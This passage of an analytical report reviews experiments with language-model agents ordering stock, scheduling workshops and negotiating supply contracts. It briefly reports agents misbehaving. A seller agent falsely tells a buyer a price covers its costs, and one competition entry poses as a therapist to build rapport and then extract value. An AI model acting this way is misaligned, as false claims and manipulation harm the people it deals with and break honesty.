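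These results depend on a well-chosen budget limit. The researchers set it at twice the total customer demand, which they knew before the game began. A pump factory would have to forecast that demand. If demand then tripled, the limit would stop the agent from buying parts for real orders, and if the forecast was far too high, the limit would hardly restrict the agent. Long and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

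More information did not always help. All four models did better when a central program sent every agent that week's customer purchases. The researchers then added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility. GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's figure alone. Data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

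For the last aid, the researchers replaced the goal "minimize total costs" with the more specific goal of minimizing the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. They describe the effect on advanced models as negligible, but in their own figures the new wording raised Qwen's average cost from 728 to 1,236 and GPT-5 mini's from 2,142 to 2,620. Editing one sentence of an agent's instructions may therefore change its orders considerably, so a company should test the new version as it would test new software.

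### Training the agents for the task

The largest improvement came from training Qwen on the game with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the results of its actions. The model plays a group of complete games. A program compares the costs that follow each order with the costs at the same point in the other games, then adjusts the model to make the orders followed by lower costs more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version. All four companies use the same model, so it learns from every position in the chain.

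Long and colleagues trained the model on customer demand that varied randomly around a constant average, then tested it on the standard pattern, in which demand jumps from 4 to 8. Training reduced the average cost of a 25-week run from 1,585 to 952, the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353, and the variation between runs from 26% to 13%. After training, no company ordered 100 or more cases in a week, although this is a loose standard when customers buy 8. The trained model's answers are still partly random, so most of the earlier instability was avoidable.

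The researchers also trained four separate models, one for each company, using only that company's costs. A chain run by these models performed worse than one run by the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to the lack of information about costs across the whole chain, but the successful version also scored each order by the later costs of the company that placed it. The clearer difference is that the successful model learned from all four positions, while each separate model learned from only one. A manufacturer and its suppliers might therefore have to pool their records to train a common model, which many would refuse to do.

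Many companies cannot retrain a model, because the developer does not release it, but they can still impose a cap. Adding a cap to the trained model brought only small further gains.

### Ordering biases and mixed teams

Other simulations help to explain the errors. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on several ordering tasks, starting with the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders once for a single day. Suppose a newspaper costs 3 and sells for 12, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The seller misses a profit of 9 for each paper they are short and loses 3 for each one left unsold. The best order therefore covers demand on 9/(9 + 3) = 75% of days, which means 75 papers. People tend to order too close to the average demand of 50.

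Most of the models also ordered too close to the average. Zhao and colleagues measure this with an anchor factor, which is 0 for the best order and 1 for the average. GPT-4o scored between 0.925 and 1, so in this example it would order 50 to 52 papers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, equivalent to 65 papers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, equivalent to 41 papers, which is below the average even though the best order is above it. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite avoided the bias. A prompt that encouraged slower reflection lowered the factor for Qwen-2.5 from 0.7 to about 0.26.

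All five models produced a bullwhip effect in the Beer Game. Gemini, which did best on the newsvendor task, had the largest effect and the highest costs. GPT-4o had among the lowest costs in the Beer Game, where delivery times are fixed, but the highest in a task with random delivery times. Its costs there were 1,090 per period, compared with 332 for GPT-4.1. A good result on one ordering task is therefore weak evidence about performance on another, especially for a factory whose suppliers deliver irregularly.

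Companies in a real supply chain are also unlikely to all use the same model. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) began with chains run by GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 and replaced one agent with a stronger reasoning model, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. They played each combination 32 times over 20 weeks. When the wholesaler, distributor or factory received the stronger agent, its own costs fell but the total cost of the chain rose. Upgrading the retailer, which sees real customer demand, brought moderate gains.

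The researchers call this behaviour self-interested, which is a little unfair because the game rewarded each agent for minimising its own costs. The result still matters for purchasing, because companies will usually give their agents the same goal. An agent can look successful in its owner's accounts while causing problems for suppliers.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether agents account for goods they have ordered but not yet received. A case on order should reduce the next order by as much as a case on the shelf. In every set-up it reduced the order by less, as it does with human players. This was true even when one of the stronger models, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, ran the whole chain.

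In this experiment, telling agents about stock and backlogs at the other companies made orders steadier. With GPT-5 at all four companies, the average variance of orders fell from 31.4 to 13.7. Long and colleagues had found that stock data often did harm. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues used random demand between 0 and 8 cases with a known distribution, whereas demand in Long and colleagues' game doubled without warning. The models and prompts also differed, so a company would have to test shared data on its own agents.

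Companies may not all need to share information. In a separate experiment in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that letting only some of the companies exchange information brought benefits comparable to full transparency. They also found that adding a stronger model to a chain run by Llama agents improved both stability and overall performance. This contradicts the result with GPT and DeepSeek, so the effect of upgrading a single agent remains unsettled.

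### Comparison with people and simple rules

The claim that agents beat people rests on a small sample. The students in Long and colleagues' study played in teams, and the benchmark of 3,207 is the average of 11 team results. A few expensive games pull that average well above the median of 1,735, and seven of the 11 teams paid less than GPT-5 mini's average of 2,142. Qwen's result is more robust. Only one team beat Qwen's average without aids, and none beat its best set-up. Its advantage is 80% over the mean team and still 62% over the median team.

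The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the researchers left out a twelfth team that ran up costs of 208,920, which would have raised the students' average more than sixfold. The remaining teams' costs still varied more than the agents' did, with a standard deviation of about 90% of the mean. Some of this variation is to be expected, because the teams consisted of different people, while each model was compared with its own earlier results. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, too, the agents' main advantage was that they had fewer disastrous results, and the typical human team was much closer to the agents than the human average was. Median order variance was 20.5 and 30.9 in two groups of people, and between 12.3 and 23.1 in the four groups of agents.

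The players in the first comparison were undergraduates. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced managers did about as well as students in the Beer Game, so students are reasonable stand-ins for managers in the game. But a purchasing manager's advantage at work comes largely from knowing the suppliers, which doesn't help in a game with one product, one supplier per company and no prices to negotiate. The game also gives the agents only figures, so it tests language models where ordinary software is strongest and doesn't test their ability to read a supplier's email.

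A simple ordering rule is a fairer benchmark for this kind of task than a student. In their earlier article, Long and colleagues observed that the newer models often topped up stock to a target level. Planning software has applied this rule for decades, at almost no cost and without any agent bullwhip. Jiang and colleagues tried a rule that adjusts the target to recent demand and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect. They considered this a drawback because they wanted to imitate human behaviour, but a manufacturer would welcome it. The test does not show that the rule also had the lowest costs.

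Simple rules also have weaknesses. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares four arrangements: a rule alone, a model alone, a model that can override the rule, and a model that supplies the rule's inputs. The rule tops up stock to a target and caps the size of each order. *SabreAgent* (2026) reuses the benchmark and reports that the rule's normalised score on artificial demand data is 0.82 when goods arrive immediately, 0.54 with a lead time of four periods and 0.11 with random lead times. An agent therefore has the most room to improve on the rule when deliveries are unpredictable.

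A language model can help with ordering without placing the orders itself. *SabreAgent*, for example, uses one to help develop an ordering policy before the simulation starts. The *gym-invmgmt* benchmark (2026) compares 29 configurations that do not use a language model with one that does, and presents that one as a diagnostic test rather than a replacement for specialised methods.

Some newer models have also played the Beer Game. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of the retailer while fixed formulas ran the other three companies. They compared nine ways of organising the agent's reasoning. Having several copies of the model discuss each order gave DeepSeek-V3 its lowest cost, 19,400, but GPT-4.1 its highest, 54,700. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and they conclude from all four models that agents are not yet reliable across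 business tasks.

None of these simulations includes the strongest models available in autumn 2026. Costs were 70% lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, so current models may do considerably better on average. Their worst runs are harder to predict, because results varied more from one run to the next with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini.

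## Tests of language models as production schedulers

Researchers have tested language models as production schedulers in simulated workshops. A scheduling agent has to fit many jobs onto shared machines, and each choice limits the next ones, whereas an agent in the Beer Game chooses one number a week.

### The job-shop problem

In the job-shop problem, a workshop has several jobs to finish on several machines. Each job consists of steps in a fixed order, and each step takes a known time on a particular machine. A machine can work on only one step at a time. The usual goal is to minimise the time from the start of the first step to the end of the last.

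Suppose the pump factory has to make three batches of parts on one lathe and one grinder:

| Batch | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Shafts | Lathe, 4 hours | Grinder, 6 hours |
| Sleeves | Lathe, 2 hours | Grinder, 1 hour |
| Flanges | Grinder, 1 hour | Lathe, 3 hours |

Suppose the scheduler always starts whichever step will finish soonest, which seems sensible. The flanges then go on the grinder and the sleeves on the lathe. When the lathe is free at hour 2, the flanges go next because they need 3 hours on it and the shafts need 4. The shafts reach the lathe at hour 5 and the grinder at hour 9. The grinder is idle from hour 3 to hour 9, and the work ends at hour 15.

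If the shafts go on the lathe first, they reach the grinder at hour 4 and leave it at hour 10. The lathe handles the other two batches in the meantime. The sleeves then need one more hour on the grinder, and the work ends at hour 11.

In the dynamic version of the problem, machines break down, customers cancel jobs and rush orders arrive without warning while work is under way. Suppose the grinder breaks down at hour 4 and takes five hours to repair. The better plan now ends at hour 16, while the short-sighted one still ends at hour 15. A scheduler can therefore win a single test by luck. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) makes this criticism of randomly generated test problems and proposes a way to control their difficulty.

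Many factories schedule with dispatching rules, which rank the waiting jobs by a simple criterion such as shortest processing time. These rules are fast and easy to inspect, so a language model should at least outperform them.

### When the model chooses every step

In *ReflecSched*, Cao and Yuan (2025) tested language models in a dynamic workshop where several machines could perform the same step. Whenever a machine was free and a job was waiting, a program described the workshop to the model and listed the permitted choices. The model picked one, and the simulator carried it out. The researchers found three weaknesses in this arrangement.

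Descriptions of processing times and job structures filled more than 70% of the prompt, but deleting them hardly changed the total completion time for models with 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters. Cao and Yuan conclude that the models make little use of this information. However, in their sample prompts the list of permitted choices also gives the processing time of each choice, so the deleted part may have been unnecessary.

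The models were also unreliable at following expert rules. The researchers built 123 problems, each with one dispatching rule that works best, and told the model which rule to use. Its schedules were still worse than those of a program that applied the rule.

The third weakness is short-sightedness. In about 80% to 90% of their decisions, the models chose the option that would finish soonest. In one problem, such a choice saved 0.05 time units on a single step but lengthened the whole schedule from 6.51 to 7.51. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote that minimising the total completion time "means" choosing the shortest step, which is false in the lathe example. It gave nearly the same reasoning in all five samples, so a majority vote among them would not have corrected the error.

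The percentage of short-sighted choices is weak evidence by itself. The 11-hour schedule for the pump parts also uses the soonest-finishing option in five of its six decisions, or 83%. Its advantage comes entirely from the one decision to put the shafts on the lathe first.

In response, Cao and Yuan built a system called ReflecSched. When a machine breaks down or a new job arrives, a program simulates many possible continuations of the schedule, using randomly chosen dispatching rules. The model compares the best continuation with the worst and writes short advice, such as keeping a certain machine free for a later job. From then on, the model's prompt contains only this advice and the current state of the workshop.

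On 38 test problems, ReflecSched beat the same model choosing directly about 71% of the time. Its schedules were on average 6.1% to 8.0% worse than the best found by any method, depending on the model, compared with 10.5% for the best conventional scheduler trained by reinforcement learning. On a second set of problems, adapted from a standard collection, three of the five models did worse than that trained scheduler, so the advantage is less consistent than the researchers suggest.

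Cao and Yuan also compared ReflecSched with the dispatching rule that turned out to be best for each problem. The schedules differed by 0.06% on larger problems and 0.93% on small ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. A factory cannot know the best rule in advance, so matching it is a good result. It is unclear how much of this result is due to the language model, because the main comparisons leave out an obvious alternative, a program that runs the same simulations and takes the most promising first step.

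The model does act on the advice. When the researchers swapped the lessons from the best and worst simulations, the schedules became much worse. A faulty simulation could therefore skew every scheduling decision until the next event triggers new advice.

### Keeping slow reasoning out of fast decisions

A language model may need seconds or minutes to answer, while some automated machines need their next instruction within milliseconds. Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026) address this in *Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* with a system called RACE-Sched. The system makes every decision using a dispatching rule written as a short computer program. In the background, a language model writes new versions of the rule at fixed intervals or when performance drops.

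Before adopting a new rule, the system compares it with the old one in a simulator under the same conditions. It accepts the new rule only if the improvement is large enough and unlikely to be due to chance. The switch is instantaneous, so the machines never wait for the model.

Applying a rule took less than 0.1 milliseconds, and producing a new one took 77 to 114 seconds. On the larger problems, the best version of RACE-Sched was 5.3% off the best known schedules, compared with 7.4% for ReflecSched and 10.2% for direct choice by the same model. On the small problems, it often did worse. With Qwen3-14B, its schedules were 10.7% off, compared with 6.7% for ReflecSched and 7.9% for direct choice. The results include rules evolved by a computer program, but no ordinary fixed rule.

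In a test with a sudden machine failure, RACE-Sched finished at 29.6 time units, while a version that kept a single rule finished at 35.0. During the benchmark runs, however, the two parts of the system took turns instead of running side by side, so the results do not show what happens while an outdated rule keeps running for a minute or two. This delay would hardly matter in the pump factory, where steps take hours, but it could matter a great deal in an automated cell that moves parts every few seconds.

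The researchers acknowledge that engineers have to build simulations of the particular factory's disturbances. A rule can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to simulate. When a new kind of disturbance occurs, the system may need several rounds of writing and testing to produce a suitable rule.

Cao and the same two colleagues report a less favourable result in *DynaSchedBench*. Most of the language-model agents they tested did not consistently beat strong dispatching rules. Agents sometimes produced worse schedules when given full information about the structure of the problem than when given a short summary. Extra tools and repeated refinement used many more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without reliably improving the results.

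The results therefore depend on which rules the model is compared with. *ALAS* (2025) reports that its planner, running on Claude 3.7, beat two rules on a standard set of job-shop problems without disruptions: always starting the shortest job and always starting the longest. Beating these two is easier than beating whichever rule works best on each problem.

### Passing the problem to a solver

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DScheLLM*, combined a language model from Huawei with an optimisation solver, which is ordinary software that searches for the best schedule under given constraints. They trained the model on 20,000 examples. The test workshop had six jobs and six machines. The model received written descriptions of changes such as a new job, a longer processing time or a maintenance period.

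The system has two modes. In the fast mode, which is for single changes, the model writes the revised schedule itself. In the slow mode, which is for several changes at once, the model updates the list of jobs and machine outages, and the solver calculates the schedule.

In the fast mode, 22 of 30 schedules were feasible, meaning they broke none of the constraints, and 14 were optimal. A factory could not have carried out the eight infeasible schedules, although Zhang and colleagues call this strong performance. An infeasible schedule might put two jobs on the same machine at once. The fast mode is also of little use in a workshop of this size, because a modern solver can schedule 36 steps almost immediately.

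In the slow mode, the solver could read everything the model produced. This does not prove that the model recorded the changes correctly, because the solver can also read a list that contains a wrong processing time. The researchers do not report how many lists were correct.

The system was poor at deciding when to use the solver. When the model chose the mode itself, it picked the fast one in all 30 cases with a single change, but also in 20 of the 30 cases with several changes. A factory would do better with a fixed rule, such as sending every change to the solver.

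### Replanning before a delay arrives

In job-shop tests, the model usually learns of a disruption when it happens. In purchasing, the warning often comes earlier, as when the seal supplier writes in week 8 about a delivery due in week 9. *REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) includes such warnings in a set of eleven planning problems, ranging from a campus tour to building a data centre.

In one problem about a family dinner, a traveller learns at 10 a.m. that his flight will land at 4 p.m. instead of 1 p.m. According to Geng and Chang, existing systems based on language models do not change the plan until 1 p.m., which wastes three hours. They give no figures for how often this happens. A purchasing agent with the same weakness would read the supplier's email but leave the pump run in place until the seals failed to arrive.

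The early version of the benchmark gives detailed results for a ride-sharing problem without disruptions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 each produced a plan that got every passenger to the airport on time, and so would have passed a check for missed deadlines, but required 123 km of driving. The shortest solution required 87 km.

The benchmark also shows how easily people make mistakes when they write down constraints. The text of the data centre problem sets a target of one million processors, but the accompanying table gives 100,000, so a model could solve either version perfectly and fail the other.

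The four studies measured different things, which makes their results hard to compare:

| Study | Task | Main comparison | Feasible schedules | Cost of replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Yuan, ReflecSched | Workshop with breakdowns, cancellations and rush orders | Dispatching rules and trained schedulers | No share reported; the simulator lists permitted choices | About 124,000 tokens for a whole larger problem, 48,000 for a small one |
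| Cao and colleagues, RACE-Sched | Similar workshops | Trained schedulers and other language-model systems | No share reported; the rule ranks permitted choices | 77 to 114 seconds for a new rule |
| Zhang and colleagues, DScheLLM | Six jobs, six machines, one or more changes | Optimal schedules from a solver | 73% in fast mode; no share reported in slow mode | Not reported |
| Geng and Chang, REALM-Bench | Eleven planning problems, some with disruptions | Shortest solution in the ride-sharing example | No share reported | Not reported |

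### Three ways to divide the work

These systems differ in how much of the decision they leave to the language model. This affects which errors can reach the shop floor.

| What the model does | What ordinary software ensures | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the schedule | Nothing, unless a separate program checks it | Impossible schedules, missing jobs, wasted time |
| Picks or writes dispatching rules | Each step is permitted | A poor rule that affects every decision until someone replaces it |
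| Translates a request into constraints for a solver | The schedule satisfies every constraint the solver received | A wrong or missing constraint, or the wrong goal |

A model that writes the schedule can make any kind of mistake, but many are easy to detect. Before releasing the plan, a company can run a simple program to find errors such as two jobs assigned to one machine at the same time. The program won't catch a schedule that is feasible but needlessly slow, like the 15-hour plan for the pump parts.

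Dispatching rules prevent impossible steps because software applies them only to jobs that are ready and machines that are free. People can also read a rule before the factory uses it, but its effects are harder to foresee. For example, a rule that always favours short jobs may keep postponing a long one.

The solver offers the strongest guarantee, but only for the constraints it was given. Suppose the request for the pump parts mentions maintenance on the grinder from hour 4 to hour 6, and the model leaves it out of the constraints. The solver puts the shafts on the lathe first and returns the 11-hour plan as optimal. When the maintenance crew arrives at hour 4, the shafts have to wait, and the work ends at hour 13. With the maintenance included, the solver would have put the sleeves on the lathe before the shafts, and the work would have ended at hour 12.

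In this case the error wastes one hour. It could do more harm if a supervisor trusted the optimal plan and postponed the maintenance instead. The solver's output would not reveal the mistake, because the plan satisfies every constraint in the file, so someone has to compare the constraints with the original request.

The model can also translate the goal wrongly. The 11-hour plan finishes the sleeves last, at hour 11, while the 15-hour plan finishes them at hour 3. If a customer needs the sleeves by hour 4, the longer plan may be better, but a solver set only to minimise the total completion time would ignore that deadline. *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* (2026) accounts for deadlines by measuring how late each job is and weighting the delays.

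For a factory that already has a solver, translation is the most sensible of these uses. The model reads the email, which the solver cannot do, and the solver reliably does the calculation. The tests do not yet show how accurate such translations are.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Even a perfect score would apply only to the simplified workshop. Several of the assumptions Cao and Yuan list concern matters that take up much of a human planner's time.

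Their model treats workers and tools as always available, so it accepts a plan that needs the same crew on two machines at once or keeps a tired crew working through the night. The researchers mention earlier scheduling research that takes workers' well-being into account, but their own tests do not.

In this simulation, the time needed to prepare a machine is also the same whatever it made before, so a scheduler gains nothing from grouping similar jobs. In a paint shop, changing from black to white requires much more cleaning than changing from white to black, so planners group similar colours. In a food factory, leaving out the cleaning time between two products could expose customers to an allergen.

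After a breakdown, the simulated job continues from where it stopped. A real casting may have cooled in the meantime and become scrap. The simulated workshop also has unlimited space for unfinished parts. Cao and Yuan explain that some semiconductor wafers must leave a chamber immediately to avoid contamination, but their mathematical model has no limit on waiting time.

Some benchmarks include maintenance. Zhang and colleagues block a machine for a set period, and *DynaSchedBench* counts preventive maintenance among its outages. In both, the scheduler must work around the outage. Neither tests whether an agent with access to the maintenance calendar would postpone an inspection to meet a delivery date.

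The events in ReflecSched and DScheLLM include neither false data nor quality holds, in which inspectors block a batch until they have tested it. The ReflecSched simulator always has correct data on which machines are working and which steps are complete. In a factory, a faulty sensor can report a broken machine as ready, or a worker may forget to record that a batch is finished. A solver would then produce a schedule that fits the recorded data but not the actual state of the factory.

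The main results also omit how many jobs each new plan moves. Zhang and colleagues instruct their model to leave unaffected steps in place but do not report whether it did. A scheduler could save an hour by rearranging the whole week, and the benchmark would count this as an improvement despite the schedule nervousness it causes.

ReflecSched, RACE-Sched and DScheLLM used small models or ones that newer models have since surpassed, so current models may make fewer errors, but the tests would still lack the missing constraints. None of the three studies gave a model write access to a working plant's schedule. Cao and Yuan describe how ReflecSched could receive data from a factory's execution software and send back recommendations, with reasons that supervisors could inspect, but they tested it only in simulation.

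## Experiments on agents negotiating supply contracts

Unlike a scheduling agent, which plans around machines, a purchasing agent deals with a supplier that earns more when the buyer pays more. To see how agents handle this conflict of interest, researchers have had one agent negotiate for the buyer and another for the supplier, without human involvement.

### A bargaining game with a known solution

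Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a simple supply contract. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer orders before it knows exactly how much it will sell. Its customers will want about 80 units if demand is high and about 40 if demand is low, with a standard deviation of 10 in either case. The buyer knows whether demand is high or low, but the seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

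The agents take turns making offers, each with a message attached, for up to ten rounds. If they never agree, both earn nothing. Delay also reduces the value of a profit, at a rate set by a number called patience. At a patience of 0.9, a profit is worth 90% of its full value if the deal comes in round 2 and 81% in round 3, while at 0.4 it is worth 40% and then 16%. The prompts give both agents both patience values, all the formulas and an instruction never to accept a contract that loses money.

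Because everything in the game is quantified, the researchers can calculate what ideal negotiators would do. If demand is low, the best order is 40 units. The buyer can expect to sell about 36 of them for $2,161, and all 40 cost $1,200 to make, leaving $961 for the two sides to divide. If demand is high, the best order is 80 units, leaving $2,161 to divide.

A buyer with high demand benefits from appearing to have low demand, because a seller asks less of a customer with little to gain. Liang and Xu compare the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own and each draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. In this equilibrium, when the buyer opens, it asks for a quantity that reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. When the seller opens, it proposes a contract that only a buyer with high demand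 would accept. A buyer with low demand refuses and proposes a smaller contract in round 2, for slightly fewer than 40 units, so that a buyer with high demand has no reason to copy it. Negotiators who follow these strategies therefore need 1.25 rounds on average.

The main test used three models from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba: a flagship, a cheaper mid-tier model and an older baseline model. Each model bargained against a copy of itself 240 times.

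| Model | Tier | Share of possible value achieved | Loss-making contracts | Buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Flagship | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | Mid-tier | 94% | 0% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Baseline | 85% | 36.2% | 40% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Flagship | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Mid-tier | 99% | 0% | 51% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Baseline | 99% | 2.9% | 44% |
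| Qwen3-Max | Flagship | 99% | 0% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B | Mid-tier | 96% | 1.7% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Baseline | 90% | 20.0% | 53% |

### Nearly every negotiation ends in a deal

The agents agreed in 98.9% of these negotiations, and their contracts achieved 95.4% of the possible value. Poorly chosen quantities account for most of the shortfall.

The agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because in this game a profitable contract always exists and neither side has anyone else to trade with, so walking away is always a mistake. The pump factory can buy its seals elsewhere, so an agent that closes nearly every deal might do badly there. The game doesn't test whether an agent would recognise a deal it ought to refuse.

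Agents took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice as many as ideal negotiators, partly because of how sellers opened. Sellers first proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between the right quantities for low demand (40) and high demand (80). A contract for 60 units wastes about $366 of the possible gain whether demand is high or low. Buyers opened much closer to the right quantity, with 78 units for high demand and 42 for low, but then haggled over the price.

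Under the game's rules, the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible value, depending on how patient the two sides were. A company should not expect to lose that much, because a round between two agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the figure as a stress test. In a real purchase, the costly delays are more likely to come from people reviewing the contract. The flagship models also took more rounds than the baseline models (3.25 against 2.75) but reached better contracts.

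### Loss-making contracts

Economists call a contract individually irrational if it leaves one party worse off than no deal. Every agent had instructions to refuse such loss-making contracts, but baseline models accepted them in 19.2% of their deals, mid-tier models in 0.6% and flagship models in none.

In one case, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units:

expected sales of about 36 units × $60 = $2,161

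$2,161 − $2,400 = −$239

The buyer's agent paid $60 a unit, the full retail price, reasoning that the offer "allows for a small profit margin". It would have earned nothing even if it had sold all 40 units. The seller made $1,200 on the deal, more than the $961 that the whole contract was worth. In another case, a seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, although the units cost $1,350 to make.

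Of the 138 loss-making contracts, 109 lost money for the buyer and 29 for the seller. The seller's calculation is easier because it only requires multiplying the quantity by the cost, while buyers have to estimate sales. Even so, a single division would have exposed the problem in the example above. Ordinary software can do this check before a contract goes out, as long as it has the right figures. The game provides them, but a factory does not resell its seals, so it would first have to decide what a seal is worth, which depends on how much a late pump would cost it.

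GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B account for nearly all the losses. They are the only two of the nine models that do not work through a problem before answering, but they are also the oldest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. Companies may still be tempted to use small, cheap models for small purchases, where contracts are most numerous and people are least likely to read them.

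The finding of no loss-making contracts among flagships rests on 720 deals, and a true rate of up to about 0.4% could produce the same result by luck. When flagships from different providers were paired, three of 480 deals (about 0.6%) were loss-making, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. At that rate, a company that closes 5,000 small contracts a year would have around 30 loss-making ones.

### Who gets the larger share

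A profitable contract can still be a poor one if the other side takes most of the gain. When each model negotiated against itself, buyers received an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. For the same product and under the same instructions, sellers earned an average of $926 and buyers $607 with GPT-5.2 on both sides, while sellers earned $131 and buyers $1,405 with Qwen3-Max on both sides.

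When a model plays itself, such a split could come from aggressive buying or timid selling. To find out which, Liang and Xu had the three flagship models play each other in both roles. The table gives the buyer's share of the gain in these games and in the games each model played against itself.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
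| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against every buyer. It tended to answer offers by adding a modest margin to its cost, whereas Gemini-3-Pro opened by demanding 82% to 92% of the gain.

Liang and Xu rank Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest in these mixed pairings because it averaged 67% as a buyer against its rivals. That average overstates its relative strength, because half of those games were against Qwen3-Max, the softest seller, which did not buy from itself in the mixed games. Against any given seller, Qwen3-Max received the largest share as a buyer, although its lead over Gemini-3-Pro against GPT-5.2 is small enough to be chance. It also bargained longest, with 4.1 to 4.7 rounds when it bought from a rival. A company that tested Qwen3-Max only as a buyer would therefore learn little about how it sells.

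These differences don't depend much on persuasion. In a further 2,160 negotiations, the agents could exchange only numbers, and the ranking of providers stayed the same. Some individual models' results did change. For example, GPT-5-mini's buyers got 42% of the gain with messages and 51% without them.

The differences the experiment found between providers may instead be differences between individual models. The three Qwen models range from 53% to 91%, a wider spread than the 30-point gap between the Qwen and OpenAI averages. The mixed pairings included only one model from each provider, so their results describe three particular models, and a new release could bargain quite differently. The prompts may also have contributed, because they told buyers that they had a private advantage and sellers that they had an information disadvantage, and models may differ in how strongly they respond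 to such a hint.

### Patience as an instruction

The biggest measured influence on the split was the pair of patience numbers in the prompt. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 why patience should matter. An agent that receives an offer can reject it and make its own a round later, so the offer only has to be worth as much as that wait. The less patient the other side is, the less it will accept. If both sides know what the deal is worth, and b and s are the patience of the buyer and the seller, a buyer that makes the first offer should receive this share:

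(1 − s) ÷ (1 − b × s)

With a patient buyer (0.9) and an impatient seller (0.4), the buyer's share is 0.6 ÷ 0.64, or 94%. With the numbers reversed, it is 0.1 ÷ 0.64, or 16%.

The agents' splits shifted in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to even. Averaged over both opening orders, ideal negotiators would give the patient buyer 91% and the impatient one 13%, while the agents gave them 71% and 40%.

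Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the split. However, the four factors in that calculation (patience, model tier, level of demand and who opens the negotiation) explain only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of it. The calculation does not include the provider as a factor. Most of the variation comes from differences between models and between repeated runs of the same model.

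A company can easily change the level of patience stated in its agent's prompt, and that level need not match what a delay really costs. When delays cost little, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, if the prompt stated their true patience. Five of the nine did better as buyers if the prompt understated their patience. GPT-4o-mini earned $278 more per negotiation that way. Impatience helped some models through quicker deals, better terms or fewer failures, although it would normally be expected to weaken a negotiator. The researchers chose the best of three settings after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

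How far this applies outside the game is uncertain, because a supplier would not normally see the buyer's prompt. If the pump factory told its agent that the line would stop in week 9 without seals, the agent might concede faster or mention the deadline to the supplier. Either would cost the factory money, but the experiment tests neither.

### Results with different prompts

Liang and Xu gave all their models the same plain instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) instead held an open competition in which people wrote and refined the prompts. The agents then negotiated with each other in scenarios ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues. According to Liang and Xu, the published version of the study covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants.

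Friendly, empathetic agents did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves, but they tended to have long conversations, which often ended without a deal. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entries. One agent, whose creator told it to win by ruthless tactics, struggled to gain much because its counterparts kept walking away. Another, which did well, played a therapist, built rapport and then used what it had learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner ranked the issues and set the point at which it would walk away.

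The evidence that a company should make its agent friendly is only a correlation, because the entrants chose their own prompts, and those who wrote friendly ones may also have written more careful ones. Friendliness also has fewer ways to affect a negotiation when the agents exchange only quantities and prices. The winner's method is a safer lesson for purchasing because it resembles what a good buyer does before calling a supplier.

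### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings and real money. In December 2025, the company had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and gave each a $100 budget. Agents then traded on the employees' behalf for a week on the company's chat platform, without asking anyone to approve a deal. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

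Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. This random assignment is the study's main strength, because it kept the better model from going systematically to people with better things to sell. For the same item, a seller represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

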